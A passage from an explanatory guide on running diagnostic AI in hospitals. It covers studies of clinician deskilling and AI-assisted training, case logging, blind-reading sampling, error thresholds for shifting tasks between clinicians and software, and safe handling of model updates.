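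Even if the AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have searched less carefully because they had become used to waiting for the software's marks, rather than because of "deskilling". They had an average of 28 years' experience, and three months is a short time in which to lose skills built up over that long. A change in habits might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill, but it would harm patients in the same way when the software was off.

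A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
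|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Their combined rate was higher afterwards than at the start, but the three doctors with the lowest starting rates did only 14 to 25 examinations each in the last phase, which raised the group's figure. The difference almost disappeared when the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each examination, so the group showed no measurable gain or loss in skill.

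The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The confidence interval for the experienced Norwegian doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. AI had not improved these doctors' results, so they may never have relied on it. The Polish doctors were also switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether.

### Tools that teach

AI can also build skill if trainees use it to learn. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Tool and Tutor?*, tested this with 336 medical students in China who had no training in diagnosing lung cancer from scans. All the students heard the same lecture, then watched a 25-minute lesson on ten real cases, with or without an AI's markings and estimates. They then diagnosed 30 new cases, again with or without the AI.

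Students rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 10. A correct answer added that number to their score and a wrong answer subtracted it, so scores could range from −300 to 300. Among students who diagnosed without AI, those who had seen it in the lesson scored 22 points higher than those who had not. Having the AI only during the test added 60 points, and students who had it both times scored highest.

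Students who had trained with the AI also used it better. They rejected its correct advice 16% of the time, compared with 23% for students who had not trained with it. Both groups rejected its wrong advice about two-thirds of the time.

Students who had the AI only in the lesson, or only in the test, were more accurate overall than those who never had it, but they missed more cancers. Only students who had it both times missed fewer. The lesson was also built around the AI's output, with a teacher explaining each marking, so the experiment does not show that trainees learn simply by working with the software.

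Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, warns of "never-skilling", in which trainees who always have AI never develop a skill. Wu recommends that trainees read a scan before seeing the AI's answer, and that they study cases the AI got wrong. Software could also search thousands of a trainee's past readings for repeated mistakes, which no supervisor has time to do. These proposals are sensible, but nobody has yet shown that they prevent never-skilling.

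### Setting up the comparison and the log

The easiest time to start measuring is before the AI goes live. In the trial plan *Artificial intelligence to improve the detection and risk stratification*, researchers will run an AI that detects lung clots on a year of scans that radiologists read without it, then let radiologists use it for the following year. The first year will show how the radiologists and the AI each perform alone on the same patients. Experts will review a sample of the scans, with and without clots, to establish the right answers. The second year will show how radiologists perform with the AI, although the patients and staff may differ from the first year's.

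Once the AI is in use, the department should log the following for every case.

| What to log | Reason |
|---|---|
| Software version and threshold | A change in either can change the results overnight |
| Whether the AI processed the case | Staff may assume it checked a scan that it skipped |
| The AI's output, and when the clinician saw it | A late alert cannot reorder the queue |
| The clinician's opinion before seeing the output, if the arrangement asks for one | The department can work out who was right when they disagreed |
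| The final decision, and the reason for any override | Reviewers can separate good reasons from habit |
| Time spent on the case | Very quick approvals may mean that nobody is checking |
| What the patient turned out to have | Both parties need the same answer to be judged against |

Cases that AI software skips are easy to overlook in testing. *Incidental pulmonary embolism detection on routine contrast-enhanced computed tomography* evaluated software that looks for clots on scans ordered for other reasons. The software did not analyse 21.3% of the eligible scans. Its sensitivity was 65.6% on the scans it analysed and 60.0% across all eligible scans.

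Someone has to be responsible for reading the log. Carey's *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight* describes a lung-clot tool in a New York network of 19 hospitals and 20 imaging centres. The researchers recommended that experts keep reviewing the AI's results and that staff get ongoing training in using it.

### Which cases to read blind

In a blind reading, a clinician reviews a case without seeing the AI's output or the original report. Comparing these readings with the patients' true diagnoses shows how well clinicians would do without the AI. The department can also run the AI alone on the same cases at little cost. When a blind reading disagrees with the original result, a panel or a later test has to settle which was right, because the blind reader can also be wrong. A reader who finds something dangerous that everyone had missed also needs a way to alert the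 patient's doctor at once.

Reading only the disagreements would be efficient but misleading. Suppose a department has 10,000 scans a year, and the AI and the radiologist disagree on 330 of them. It chooses half of the disagreements and 5% of the agreements at random for blind reading. It finds 20 wrong results among the disagreements and three among the agreements. To estimate the yearly total, it divides each count by the chance that a case was chosen:

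Disagreements = 20 ÷ 0.5 = 40 wrong results

Agreements = 3 ÷ 0.05 = 60 wrong results

Most of the mistakes are in cases where the AI and the radiologist agreed, although the sample contained only three such mistakes. The estimate for these cases is therefore rough, and the yearly total could be anywhere from about 12 to 175. A department that wanted a better estimate would have to review more cases where the two agreed.

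Khosravi and Huo worked out how to spend a fixed budget for such readings. Their rule selects more cases of kinds whose results are hard to predict and fewer of kinds that are expensive to read. The chance of selection falls with the square root of the cost, so a kind of case that costs four times as much to read is half as likely to be selected. The rule also allocates more of the budget to whichever comparison is harder to settle, the one with the clinician alone or the one with the AI alone.

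In simulations where one comparison was much harder than the other, the rule led to the correct conclusion, that the pair beat both alternatives, in 77% of runs, compared with 65% for a standard method. When the two comparisons were equally hard, the standard method did better, at 44% compared with 39%. A department starting out can use fixed shares, as in the example, as long as it chooses cases at random and records the probabilities used.

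The department can also use blind readings to watch for skill loss, by tracking each clinician's unaided accuracy on cases of similar difficulty. Switching the AI off on randomly chosen days, as the Polish centres did, would allow a fair comparison of work with and without it. Clinicians who have to take over when the software fails also need this practice in working without it.

### When to move a stage

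The department should agree in advance which results would make it change the arrangement.

| Sign | Likely response | Check first |
|---|---|---|
| Blind readers find too many misses among cases the AI cleared | Move the stage back to the clinician | Whether the scanner, the patients or the software changed |
| Overrides are rising, and the panel usually sides with the clinician | Move the affected type of case back | Whether one type of case explains the rise |
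| Clinicians miss most errors planted in practice drafts | Have clinicians record their own result first | Whether they have enough time to review |
| Clinicians' unaided accuracy is falling | Give clinicians regular cases without AI | Whether the cases became harder |
| Over many cases, the AI alone does better than the pair, including on serious misses | Move the stage on to the AI | Whether the software is authorised to work alone |
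| The panel usually sides with the AI on overrides | Show clinicians the AI's output earlier, or let it decide more cases | Whether clinicians had information the AI lacked |
| Overrides have become rare | Leave the stage where it is for now | Whether the flags that clinicians accept are correct |

The last sign is ambiguous, as was the fall in rejected flags by the second year of the lung-clot study. The developer also improved the display during that study, which may have made the flags more convincing. Reading a sample of accepted flags blind would help show whether such a change is good for patients.

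A limit on errors has to allow for chance. Suppose the department accepts errors in 1% of the films an AI clears, and it rereads 300 of them every three months. It should expect three errors each time. At that rate, six or more would occur by chance in about 8% of quarters, and eight or more in about 1%, so eight is a reasonable trigger for a formal review.

But if the true error rate doubled to 2%, the department would reach eight errors in only about one in four quarters, and there would be a 30% chance of a whole year passing without a review. It should therefore also check the total over several quarters. It should investigate any error that seriously harms a patient, whatever the count.

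Moving a stage back to clinicians should be quick, because they still know how to do the work. Handing a stage to the AI should be slower, and the department can start with one type of case, keep rereading a sample, and extend the change only if the results remain good.

### What a model update changes

Updating the AI changes the arrangement, and a version that makes fewer errors on its own does not guarantee fewer errors after clinicians review its output. Suppose the current version makes 40 errors in 1,000 cases. Clinicians have learned where it tends to go wrong, such as on blurred bedside films, and they correct 30 of the errors, leaving ten. The new version makes only 30 errors, but 20 of them are on films that the old version got right, so clinicians may not know to look for them.

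| | Errors by the AI | Corrected by clinicians | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| New version, familiar errors | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| New version, unfamiliar errors | 20 | 8 | 12 |

With the new version, 14 errors reach patients instead of ten, although the AI itself makes a quarter fewer.

Before switching to the new version, the department should run both versions on stored cases with known answers and list every case on which they differ. Clinicians can then study the new errors before encountering them in patient care. The new version should next run on current cases for a few weeks with its results hidden from clinicians, in case recent scans or patients differ from the stored ones. The department also has to choose the threshold again, because the old one may not suit the new version's scores.

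After switching to a new version of the AI, the department should increase the share of blind readings for a time and analyse the results separately from those of the old version. It also has to repeat both comparisons, with the clinician alone and with the AI alone, because the earlier results came from the old version. A new scanner, a different group of patients or a large change in staff is a reason to do the same. The department needs to be able to restore the old version the same day if the new one does worse, so it should ask about this before signing the contract.
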